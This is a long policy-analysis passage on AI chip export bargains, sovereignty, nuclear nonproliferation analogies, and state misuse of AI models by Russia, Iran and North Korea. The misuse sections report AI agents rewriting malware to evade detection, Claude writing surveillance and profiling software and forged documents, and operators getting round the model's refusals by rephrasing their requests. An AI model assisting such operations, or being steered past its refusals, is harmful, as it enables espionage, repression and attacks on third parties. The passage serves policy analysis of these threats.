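The threat also depends on American officials being willing to carry it out. Senator Elizabeth Warren objects that the UAE royal behind both G42 and the investment firm MGX secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) adds that MGX used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. BIS has promised to "favorably review" MGX's own chip applications. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the official reasons for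 the July rule include the UAE's help in the war against Iran, its close commercial ties with the United States and its commitment to effective export controls. An administration that values the UAE for reasons besides export controls may be slow to punish it over chips.

Saudi Arabia has a weaker version of the deal. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised HUMAIN, the Saudi state-backed AI company, and G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each allotment is equivalent to at least 80,000 H100s, more than the basic quota the diffusion rule would have given either company's entire country. But Saudi Arabia is not in A:5, so it still depends on licences. HUMAIN plans 2,200 megawatts of data centres, enough for well over a million chips, so it has a strong reason to keep Washington satisfied for years.

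Neither arrangement has yet produced much public evidence about compliance. The clearest result so far is that G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers, which happened before most of the chips arrived.

### The American exports program

For countries without the Gulf's money, the US government has set up a program to promote ready-made AI packages. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. American officials then present the chosen packages to foreign governments and companies.

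The rules mostly concern who may sell. Normally, at least 51% of the content of a package's hardware, by value, must be American, and its models must have an American majority owner. An open-weight model from a friendly country can qualify if an American company deploys and supports it, but no package may contain one from a Chinese developer. Chinese companies may not join as members, subcontractors or local partners either. In exceptional cases a foreign company can lead the hardware or model part of a package, but only for sales in its own country.

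Companies submitted 78 applications to the program by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In mid-November the Commerce Department selected 33 groups, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). By then the department had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) lists the benefits as help from American diplomats, faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single foreign deal without offering a complete package.

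The program is a weak way to govern the use of AI. Sellers must describe their security measures, but the call for proposals requires no promises from the buyer's government. Any promises would have to come from an export licence or a separate agreement. CNAS (2025), the think tank that estimated chip smuggling into China, recommended building the program on national security standards and using public money only for exports that companies would not make without it.

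The program may not change many sales either. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, notes that American companies' own sales channels seem to work well and that the government could claim credit for deals that would have happened anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil want officials to use the program to pursue foreign policy aims instead of approving whatever industry already planned. The department named the first groups only in November, so there are no results yet to show whether the program changes sales.

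### What China offers

China's most attractive offer is models that governments can download without negotiating an agreement. A ministry that uses Kimi or Qwen this way makes no promises about customers, re-export or its relations with Washington, and mostly has to follow a short licence. China gives up leverage over that copy but gains influence over which models developers abroad build on.

Governments that also want buildings and equipment can turn to Chinese companies and lenders. Senegal opened a national data centre in 2021 with a Chinese loan and Huawei's technical help, and its president ordered the government to move its data there. Huawei has also opened cloud regions in Saudi Arabia and Egypt. These projects create more dependence than downloading a model does, because the customer needs spare parts, maintenance and trained staff. But Huawei is short of AI chips, so building a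 rival to the UAE's campus would be much harder for it than building a useful government data centre.

China also offers governments membership in an international body. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to keep AI from becoming exclusive to a few countries and companies. The extra support for technology exports among members promised in the October 2026 draft could turn membership into a deal like the American one. It is unclear what members would have to do in return, and nothing China has announced would require them to control the misuse of models they already have.

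The United States and China compete to supply other governments with AI. The Carnegie Endowment found that when Saudi Arabia faced limits on American chips, it expanded its joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and invested in Zhipu. HUMAIN, the Saudi state-backed AI company, has since said it will not buy Huawei equipment. Saudi Arabia thus used each supplier to improve its terms with the other, and other governments with money or energy to offer can do the same.

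### Powers that only the recipient has

Once a chip has left the source state, the government of the country where it sits has the best means of controlling it. In July 2025, for example, Malaysia's trade ministry began to require a permit for exporting American high-performance AI chips or moving them through the country. Under the same law, traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they have reason to suspect somebody will misuse the goods.

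Malaysia introduced its permits about ten days after press reports that Washington was planning to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, so American pressure evidently helped produce them. There is no good public count of the shipments Malaysian officers have stopped. The American licence rule of November 2026 covers Malaysia despite the permits, so American officials either doubt that the permits work or want a second check.

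Requiring a permit at the port does not stop foreigners from using chips inside the country. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on about 300 rented servers. At eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips. If they were H100s, that would be about three times the number that now triggers the American rental rule. The engineers could take the finished model home without moving any of the chips.

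A host government has power over data centres because they need land, water, electricity and planning permission. In 2024 the Malaysian state of Johor turned down nearly 30% of applications for new ones, mainly to protect its water and power supplies. A host government could use the same power to require operators to record who rents large numbers of chips and let inspectors check.

Local law can also reach companies that run open models for others. In a letter quoted by Woodward and Rogoyski, the Little Tech Association, an American start-up group, points out that most people will use the largest open models through specialised hosts, even though the weights are public. A host can check customers' identities, keep logs and limit the number of requests. No American or Chinese export rule gives officials the right to inspect a Brazilian company that runs GLM-5.3 for Brazilian customers, but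 Brazil could start licensing such companies immediately. Criminals with their own servers would escape licensing, as would customers who moved to a host abroad, but both would need to make more effort.

Prosecution depends on the recipient state even more. American prosecutors can charge a hacker in another country, but they need the local police to arrest him. Governments can also require companies to report serious incidents, which would help neighbours fix the same weakness. The European Union's AI Act already requires such reports from providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, including open ones.

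These powers are useful against companies and criminals, but they do little when the government itself is the attacker, because a government that hacks its neighbours will not report the incident or prosecute the hackers.

### How nuclear suppliers bound their customers

Governments have tried before to attach conditions to technology they supply. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and his Atoms for Peace programme helped dozens of countries get research reactors. The early conditions were often vague. India promised to use a reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States, only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the test peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but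 India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offered the bargain to all states. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. A state that signs also gains some confidence that its neighbours are bound by the same promise, which may be worth more to it than the technology.

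After the Indian test, the main suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed on common export conditions. Since 1992 their club, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has required most customers to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. Without common conditions, a buyer who dislikes one supplier's terms can go to another.

Nuclear inspections also had to improve. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was under IAEA safeguards when it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors had been checking the sites that Iraq declared, and they uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, but each state decides whether to accept it.

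The nuclear nonproliferation system has worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because alliances, cost and domestic politics also discouraged states from building them.

Researchers disagree about whether the supply part of the bargain helped. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not much more likely than others to seek or get weapons. He argued that such programmes attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies, and that a country dependent on imported fuel and reactors has more to lose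 from sanctions. If Miller is right, dependence on American AI chips could restrain a government in the same way.

The UAE made a similar agreement over nuclear technology in 2009, when it gave up the right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory in return for cooperation with the United States. It then bought four reactors from South Korea, and it imports their fuel. The agreement lets the UAE ask for new terms if the United States offers another country in the region a better deal. The Saudi government would probably want a similar clause in a chip agreement.

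### Where copying breaks the comparison

The chips in a data centre are fairly similar to nuclear equipment, but the models that run on them are not.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to count it | By weight, with some error | One by one | Impossible once copies exist |
| What use does to it | Uses up the fuel | Little, but chips become outdated | Nothing |
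| Whether the supplier can take it back | Yes, under many agreements | Yes, in principle | No, because the user can keep a copy |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb | 64 or fewer to run a model, about 100,000 to train a frontier one | One copy |

An inspector can count chips more easily than plutonium powder. But if the UAE's campus held three million chips and an inspection accounted for 99.9% of them, the missing 3,000 would be enough to run 46 copies of Kimi K3, though too few to train a frontier model. A government could also run a downloaded model on chips it has declared. An inspector looking at the servers cannot tell whether the model is translating letters or looking for a way to hack into a foreign power station.

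Finding out would require either access to the software or chips that record their own use. Scher lists both among possible ways to verify an agreement on AI research, along with interviews and searches. As a warning, he cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The other state may not refuse, but no member has ever used this right. Searching a rival's data centre for a file that fits on one hard drive would be at least as awkward.

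The nuclear model therefore suits large training centres much better than it suits the use of existing AI models. A supplier can insist on inspections before it delivers chips for a new centre, and stop selling if the recipient breaks the rules. Neither measure helps control a model that the recipient has already downloaded.

AI also has no suppliers' group. The United States and the Soviet Union opposed each other almost everywhere, but neither wanted more states to get nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no common conditions for exporting chips or publishing models, and each treats the other's restrictions as a sales opportunity.

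### Sovereignty as a motive

Many governments fear dangerous AI less than American supporters of these bargains often assume. According to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based partly on a June 2026 workshop, they worry more about depending on foreigners and losing the value of their data. They see large-scale cyberattacks, biological weapons and rogue AI agents as remote problems. When the US government cut off Anthropic's strongest models that month, people abroad reacted mainly to the "kill switch", not to the dangers of the models.

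In the memo, sovereignty means the ability to make choices in the national interest, since hardly anyone thinks full self-sufficiency is feasible. Governments pursue it by seeking guaranteed access to foreign AI while building a domestic alternative, often from an open model. They also look for something they can threaten to withhold, such as minerals, cheap energy or access to a large market. The threat may work only once, because companies will then look for other suppliers.

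Woodward and Rogoyski put rough costs on what a state without a frontier developer can get.

| Form of sovereignty | What the state pays for | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | Its own chips, with open or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| National models | Fine-tuning open models for local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
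| Evaluation and talent | People who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Data and legal control | Laws and officials to audit AI systems | Modest |

They also advise buying from at least two suppliers, preferably one from each source state, and regularly practising the switch to the open-weight fallback. In June 2026, the US government similarly told its own security agencies to use a variety of suppliers and keep control of their systems.

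Britain, a rich recipient state, has strong researchers and a respected testing institute, and has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. More money would help, but it would not guarantee British users access to American models.

A government that avoids relying on one company may also end up relying on another. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The Stanford memo considers a "third stack", in which middle powers would pool their purchases around open models and varied hardware. This would give them more bargaining power, but they would have to agree on common standards, and the US government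 could undermine the group by offering individual members better terms.

Sovereignty is an obstacle to securing safety commitments, but it also offers an opportunity. A government may refuse foreign inspectors on principle but welcome help building its own testing institute. It can then, for its own reasons, identify dangerous uses of AI and share what it learns.

### When an open model will do

Any condition costs the government that accepts it something. Suppose a ministry values a year of guaranteed access to the best American model at $100 million and the best open model at $80 million, after all other costs. It will accept conditions that cost it up to $20 million. If a new open model is worth $95 million to the ministry, that limit falls to $5 million, even though the American model is still better.

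This objection is strong against attaching demands to ordinary uses of AI, such as translation or answering citizens' questions, but weaker for a few difficult tasks. The Stanford memo suggests that governments may still want frontier access for those tasks, and that the United States could offer it in exchange for safety and security commitments. Defending a national network is plausibly one such task, because defenders most need the better tool in the months before an open model catches up.

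Large chip orders are a better basis for a bargain, because Huawei cannot replace Nvidia at that scale. The supplier also keeps its leverage after delivery. If the world's computing power keeps doubling about every nine months, a state that receives no new chips will have a quarter of its present share after 18 months. That would worry the UAE, which wants to be a centre of AI, but it may not matter to a government that only wants to run one surveillance system.

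### Access that Washington can revoke

The US government wants to be able to cut off a partner that breaks its promises, while the partner wants to know that it won't be cut off. A guarantee that fully satisfied the partner would leave the US unable to enforce its conditions.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate for years, until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. European governments paid for their own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Russia revived its system and China built one. After the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

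Woodward and Rogoyski propose published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for customers. These would help, because most governments can accept a supplier that would cut them off for selling chips to Russia, as long as it wouldn't do so over a tariff dispute. But one administration's promise only weakly binds the next, and the Stanford memo concludes that without trust, assurances matter less than what each side can do to the other.

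The alternative is to give the recipient a model it can keep. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarises a proposal by Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri to include carefully evaluated open-weight models in American export packages for countries that care most about sovereignty. This would make the offer more credible, and the United States would give up little control as long as equally capable Chinese models are public.

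### Deals that spread the capability

An agreement can also create the danger it was meant to prevent. The Carnegie Endowment sets out the case against building large data centres in the Gulf. Physical access would make it easier for the host government to steal model weights, and there is a precedent for spying on American technology companies, since Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 to collect private information. Chinese spies might also find a Gulf data centre easier to enter than an American one. In a crisis, the host could seize the site, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. And with enough chips, a third or fourth country could join the race to build frontier models, which would leave less time for safety tests.

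Supporters of the deals reply that these governments will get AI in any case and that an American company on site can see what happens there. This argument is fair for modest data centres, which China could help build, but much weaker for millions of chips, which only the United States can supply. An agreement of that size could give the UAE the computing power to train a frontier model, which is the main difference between a source state and a recipient.

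The UAE is also becoming a supplier. In 2026 it financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. Conditions that bind only the first buyer will not cover such projects, so an agreement needs terms on re-export and on who may use machines that the buyer finances in other countries.

A supplier can limit the risk by releasing chips in stages, each after an inspection, and keeping the most sensitive weights out of the country. If the recipient then seized the site, it would have the chips delivered so far but no frontier model to run on them, and it would have trouble replacing broken parts.

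### Too few people to negotiate

Each agreement needs officials who understand export law, data centres and the other country's politics, and there are not many of them. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that officials warned of staff shortages at the Commerce and State Departments. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the exports program as delayed and sometimes confused before it had accepted any applications.

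*America's AI Exports Program*, from the Washington think tank IFP, concludes that the US government lacks the diplomats and technical staff to make deals and influence regulation in every market. CNAS proposes concentrating on "swing markets", strategically important countries where companies may invest too little on their own. That makes sense for selling technology, but to reduce risk, officials would choose some different countries, such as those where smugglers transship chips or where lightly regulated hosts rent them out to anyone.

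A regional group such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could agree on a standard permit for re-exporting chips and a standard set of duties for data centres, so that American negotiators would not need a new text for each member. The nuclear suppliers did something similar when they agreed on common guidelines.

More staff would not get unwilling governments to sign. A government accepts conditions because it wants a good relationship with the source state, or at least wants its chips. Malaysia and the UAE have a lot to lose from a breach. A government already under sanctions gets few American chips anyway, can download the same open models as everyone else, and so has little reason to let inspectors in.

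## Russia, Iran and North Korea: observed use and possible responses

American export rules and company policies already exclude Russia, Iran and North Korea, so further controls at the source would deny them little more. Hackers and officials working for each of the three have still used American models, and some have used open-weight ones.

### Russia

The best-documented case is an espionage operation that Anthropic described in September 2026. The hackers' methods and targets matched those of Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. They copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected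 guests' traffic to their own servers, which offered malware for computers and phones.

Claude, a hosted model, helped at every stage. It built phishing sites, ran commands on victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware, then rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Security companies normally slow attackers by sharing the signature of new malware so that everyone can block it, but automatic rewriting removes much of that delay.

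How much the model added is unclear. The same Russian service broke into American government agencies through SolarWinds software in 2020, before such models existed, and Anthropic found no entirely new technique in any of the hacking operations it described. Claude mostly replaced labour, so a few people could attack more victims at once.

Russian hackers have also used an open-weight model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LAMEHUG, malware that it linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. LAMEHUG prompted Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands that would collect files and system information from the victim's computer. The model ran on Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have closed the hackers' account, although they could then have run their own copy. The gain was small, because a programmer could have written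 the commands in advance. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) treated such malware as the start of a new phase, in which attackers use AI during live operations.

By May 2026, hackers linked to Russia were hiding malicious code among large amounts of harmless code written by AI, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). One program used against Ukrainian organisations checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, although it did not need the result. Google did not name the AI model.

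The size of propaganda's audience has depended much more on the outlet than on the AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. Its promoters used ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. They used it mainly to produce social media posts, most of which few people saw. The institute's own articles didn't need AI, since 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work.

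A Russian operator in the Central African Republic reached a real audience because he already had a radio station founded by the Wagner mercenary group. He used Claude for scripts, staff contracts and forged government documents. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so he attributed the accusations to anonymous sources.

In one Russian project, a team used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. A small language model on board each drone was to decide when to attack, observe or return. The team tested its code in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. Anthropic concluded that the members were probably freelancers. It could not verify their claims of government funding, so the project may not belong to the state.

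### Iran

Iranian users employed Claude mainly against other Iranians. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units that it associates with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit said it had profiled 6,388 people in one year. It used Claude to build a web interface for Arman, a case-management system that records a person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. The other unit built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected the identities of social media users.

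Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often agreed to write profiling software. The Iranian government could have hired programmers for this work, so Claude probably saved it time and money without giving it an entirely new power, though this is still serious for the people profiled.

Another user compiled handbooks for targeting American naval forces in the region, using ships' transponder data, captions on military photographs and searches of commercial satellite images. Anthropic did not connect the handbooks to any attack. All the information was public, but collecting it by hand would have taken far longer, and a ship's position soon goes out of date.

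Iran's hackers have made more routine use of Google's Gemini. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports that the group APT42 used generative AI, including Gemini, to find email addresses, research its targets and translate messages meant to deceive them. Three state propaganda bodies used Claude to plan campaigns and prepare material in six languages. Some of the material appeared on channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards, but Anthropic did not find that it reached a large foreign audience.

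### North Korea

North Korea uses hacking to earn money as well as to spy. Google observed the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test code that exploits them. Google judged that the group could hardly have managed so many exploits without AI.

*North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) describes Google's findings about a suspected North Korean group that attacked cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The hackers took advantage of coding assistants that their victims had already installed, so they did not need AI accounts of their own. A ban on North Korean customers cannot stop this, because the customer is an ordinary company in a permitted country.

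AI may have made the greatest difference to North Korea's remote workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false names and send their wages home. In August 2025, Anthropic described some who apparently could not write code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet held jobs at large American technology companies. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described fake applicants whose behaviour fitted the North Korean schemes, but OpenAI could not establish their nationality.

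There is also direct evidence that North Korean hackers run models themselves. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that the espionage group Kimsuky had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs for running downloaded models on one's own computer. The group also had tools that let a model search a collection of documents. Deccan Chronicle's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026) explains that this setup would let Kimsuky analyse stolen files without sending them to an outside company. Genians thinks Kimsuky is still building its abilities, so the tools are better evidence of its plans than of any successful attack.

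### Domestic models and computing power

Russia's main chatbots come from the internet company Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber. Yandex began training YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025, from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and T-Bank built its T-pro 2.0 on Qwen3. Sber says it trained its GigaChat models from scratch, but the 702-billion-weight model it published in November 2025 closely follows the design of DeepSeek V3. Russia could therefore keep making models if China stopped publishing weights, but its models would probably improve more slowly.

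Iran's known models depend more heavily on foreign ones. The Iranian company Part AI built its Persian-language model Dorna on Meta's Llama 3, and researchers at the University of Tehran built PersianMind on Llama 2. Both have fewer than ten billion weights, far too few to compete with GLM-5.3. They are civilian models, however, and the security services may well use larger Chinese models without having announced it.

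Russia has much more computing power than Iran. Yandex's three best-known supercomputers, presented in 2021, contain 3,776 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. Russia has since obtained more. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia within five months. At eight chips each, they could have held almost 8,900 chips. If these were all H100s and properly connected, they would be enough to repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in about two weeks, but a large frontier run needs more than ten times as many.

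Iran's Simurgh supercomputer, announced in 2021, initially ran at 0.56 petaflops. A single server with eight H100s is about as fast at the type of arithmetic normally used to rate supercomputers. Iran has probably imported better chips since, but there is no reliable public count of such chips in Iran or North Korea.

North Korea can afford some AI chips. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and the eight chips needed to run GLM-5.3 would cost less than 0.02% of that. North Korea would have more trouble finding someone to sell it thousands of chips than paying for them.

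### What providers cannot see

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can study misuse of their own services in detail. But they receive no data when somebody runs a downloaded model on a private computer, so public evidence greatly overrepresents hosted American models. The next table shows how a few cases came to light, including one from Mali that illustrates this problem especially well.

| Case | Where the model ran | How investigators learned of it |
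|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage in Ukraine and Europe | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's own records |
| Iranian surveillance software | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's own records |
| LAMEHUG | Hugging Face's servers | Malicious emails to Ukrainian officials |
| Kimsuky's document tools | The hackers' own systems | Software left on the hackers' infrastructure |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | The state's own systems | A consultant used Claude to help build it |

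Mali's state intelligence service obtained a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks. The system can produce a report on any phone number without requiring a court order. A consultant used Claude to write the software, but the finished system runs an open-weight model on the government's own machines. Anthropic closed his account, which stopped his work but did not affect the system. If he had written the software with an open-weight model instead of Claude, Anthropic would never have learned of it.

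A provider that catches a malicious user may see only part of the operation. OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a group, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write instructions for another company's video generator. Careless users are also easier to identify. Anthropic identified several Iranians because they named their employers in conversation, and a more careful officer might have passed for an ordinary programmer.

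Other biases make AI look more important than it is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, so they are not typical of misuse, and security companies attract customers by finding new threats. In July 2025, Microsoft found more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, over twice as many as in July 2024, but the count may have risen partly because Microsoft searched harder or got better at detecting them.

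Google reported no fundamental change in what state hackers could do in late 2025, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. That judgement came before Mythos Preview and before an open model could reliably build attacks.

Russians and Iranians went to considerable trouble to use Claude and ChatGPT when they could have downloaded an open model such as Qwen, so they probably found the American services better or easier to use, at least until mid-2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that Chinese operators also used ChatGPT, although China's own strategy for such work stresses local open-weight models. As open models improve, operators will have less reason to accept the risk of being watched, and providers may see fewer cases even if total misuse grows.

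### Sanctions, indictments and naming the attacker

Sanctions and criminal charges have rarely made these governments stop hacking. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over the attack on Sony Pictures, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and the WannaCry malware. He has never stood trial. Chainalysis estimates that North Korean hackers stole a record $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. In 2020 prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included NotPetya. In April 2022 their unit tried again to cut off electricity in part of Ukraine.

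These measures work better on people who need banks, customers or foreign travel. The United States imposed sanctions on the Russian criminal group Evil Corp in 2019, which made it risky for victims to pay ransoms. The group kept hacking but repeatedly changed the names of its programs to hide who was behind them. In 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, who kept North Korean workers' laptops at her house in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping them get jobs at more than 300 companies. Prosecutors can pursue helpers in the United States even when they can't easily reach people in North Korea.

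The best targets for AI sanctions are therefore resellers, front companies and chip smugglers. Sanctioning them would make access slower and more expensive, though AI also makes evasion cheaper. A manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find middlemen in China and Hong Kong for European equipment, write to suppliers without naming the real customer, and calculate the extra cost of each step. Software agents collected prices for about 40 items per tender. Sanctions forced the Russians to pay these middlemen, but Claude did paperwork that would otherwise have occupied a clerk.

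Publicly naming an attacker does little harm to the government responsible. In July 2022, an Iranian cyberattack disrupted Albania's government services. Albania blamed Iran that September and expelled Iranian diplomats. Naming Iran helped allies support Albania but did not prevent a second attack, which hit Albania's border-control system within days.

AI also makes attribution harder. Investigators used to take a large, sophisticated operation as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic says this no longer works, because one person with an AI agent can now run a similar operation. Investigators still have other clues, such as language, targets and servers.

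Attribution helps most when it comes with technical details that potential victims can use. Microsoft's July 2026 account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks would have let other hotels check their settings, even if nobody was sure which Russian agency was responsible.

### Threats of retaliation

A threat can work against a government that has something to lose and can stop the attacks. After a Russian ransomware group shut down a major American fuel pipeline in May 2021, President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 sectors that were off limits to attack. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 suspected members of REvil, another ransomware group. The next month Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation ended. On the morning of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and neighbouring countries. The threat may have persuaded Russia to arrest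 some criminals, but it did not prevent an attack that Russia considered useful in a war.

A threat to retaliate for using AI would be even less convincing than a threat to retaliate for hacking, because outsiders cannot check which model a Russian office uses. Governments would do better to threaten retaliation for particular harms, such as attacks on hospitals or nuclear plants, whatever tools the attacker used. Deterrence would then work the same way whether or not the attacker used an open-weight model. Such threats would not deter the thousands of smaller thefts and intrusions that no government would risk a war over.

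The US State Department believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. Both already have strong reasons to fear retaliation for a large biological attack, but only if others can prove that the outbreak was deliberate. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of the chikungunya virus would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak. Laboratories that can trace a pathogen's origin therefore help deter such attacks. Anthropic's published biology cases do not name the countries involved, so they cannot show whether Russia, Iran or North Korea has used Claude for biological weapons work.

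### Pressure through China

China has more influence over North Korea than any other country because it accounts for most of North Korea's trade. When Beijing enforced new UN sanctions, its imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018. North Korea held talks with the United States and paused its long-range missile tests, but it kept its nuclear weapons. Since that pressure did not make North Korea give up the weapons, it is unlikely to give up the hacking that pays for them.

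China is more likely to agree to smaller requests. It could send home the North Korean remote workers who live there, as the UN required by the end of 2019, and close the trading companies that resell restricted equipment. It could also make Chinese cloud providers check who rents large numbers of chips. These steps would make large operations harder, though they would not affect a model that Kimsuky has already downloaded.

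China's own record suggests when such pressure works. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with commercial spying in 2014 and threatened sanctions in 2015. That September, Xi promised not to steal trade secrets for Chinese companies. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by Chinese groups had been falling since mid-2014, over a year before the promise. By late 2018, American officials were saying that China had broken the promise. The pressure apparently led China, which wanted good trade relations, to carry out fewer break-ins for a few years. Beijing would need a similar reason to put pressure on others, and it has little reason to pressure Russia, a partner it does not want weakened.

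### Talks about a few dangers

Hostile governments can agree to do something that each would do anyway if it were confident the other would too. Keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons is the best candidate. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of such decisions, and China and the United States made a joint statement to the same effect in 2024. By 2025 Russia had made no equally explicit public promise. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for launching a counterattack if its leaders had been killed, and Russian commanders have said that it still exists.

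A Russian promise not to automate launch decisions would be almost impossible to verify, because no government will show its launch software to an enemy. It could still be useful, because officers could cite it against a contractor who proposed automating part of the decision, and both sides could discuss what to do after a false warning.

North Korea is more dangerous in this respect because its 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not say that a computer would order the strike, so negotiators could use a first meeting to ask who would. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so there is nothing to negotiate with it on this subject.

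Talks on cyberattacks have a mixed record. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction link for urgent messages about cyber incidents. After Russian hackers stole and leaked Democratic emails, President Obama used the link shortly before the 2016 election to warn Russia against further interference. The hackers did not change any votes, but nobody outside the Russian government knows whether the warning was the reason.

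Wider political agreements may do more to limit hacking. Iranian hackers attacked the websites of dozens of American financial companies from late 2011 to mid-2013, then mostly stopped as serious nuclear negotiations began. The timing suggests that Iran did not want to spoil the negotiations, though the banks' defences had also improved. Limits on hacking may therefore be easier to secure as part of a deal about something Iran values, such as relief from sanctions, than in separate talks about AI.

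### Defences that need nobody's consent

Woodward and Rogoyski found that the AI-assisted campaigns observed by mid-2026 exploited familiar weaknesses, such as old software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. A power company can fix these without Russia's cooperation. Such repairs will offer less protection against models that find unknown flaws by themselves, but attackers don't need unknown flaws while the known ones remain.

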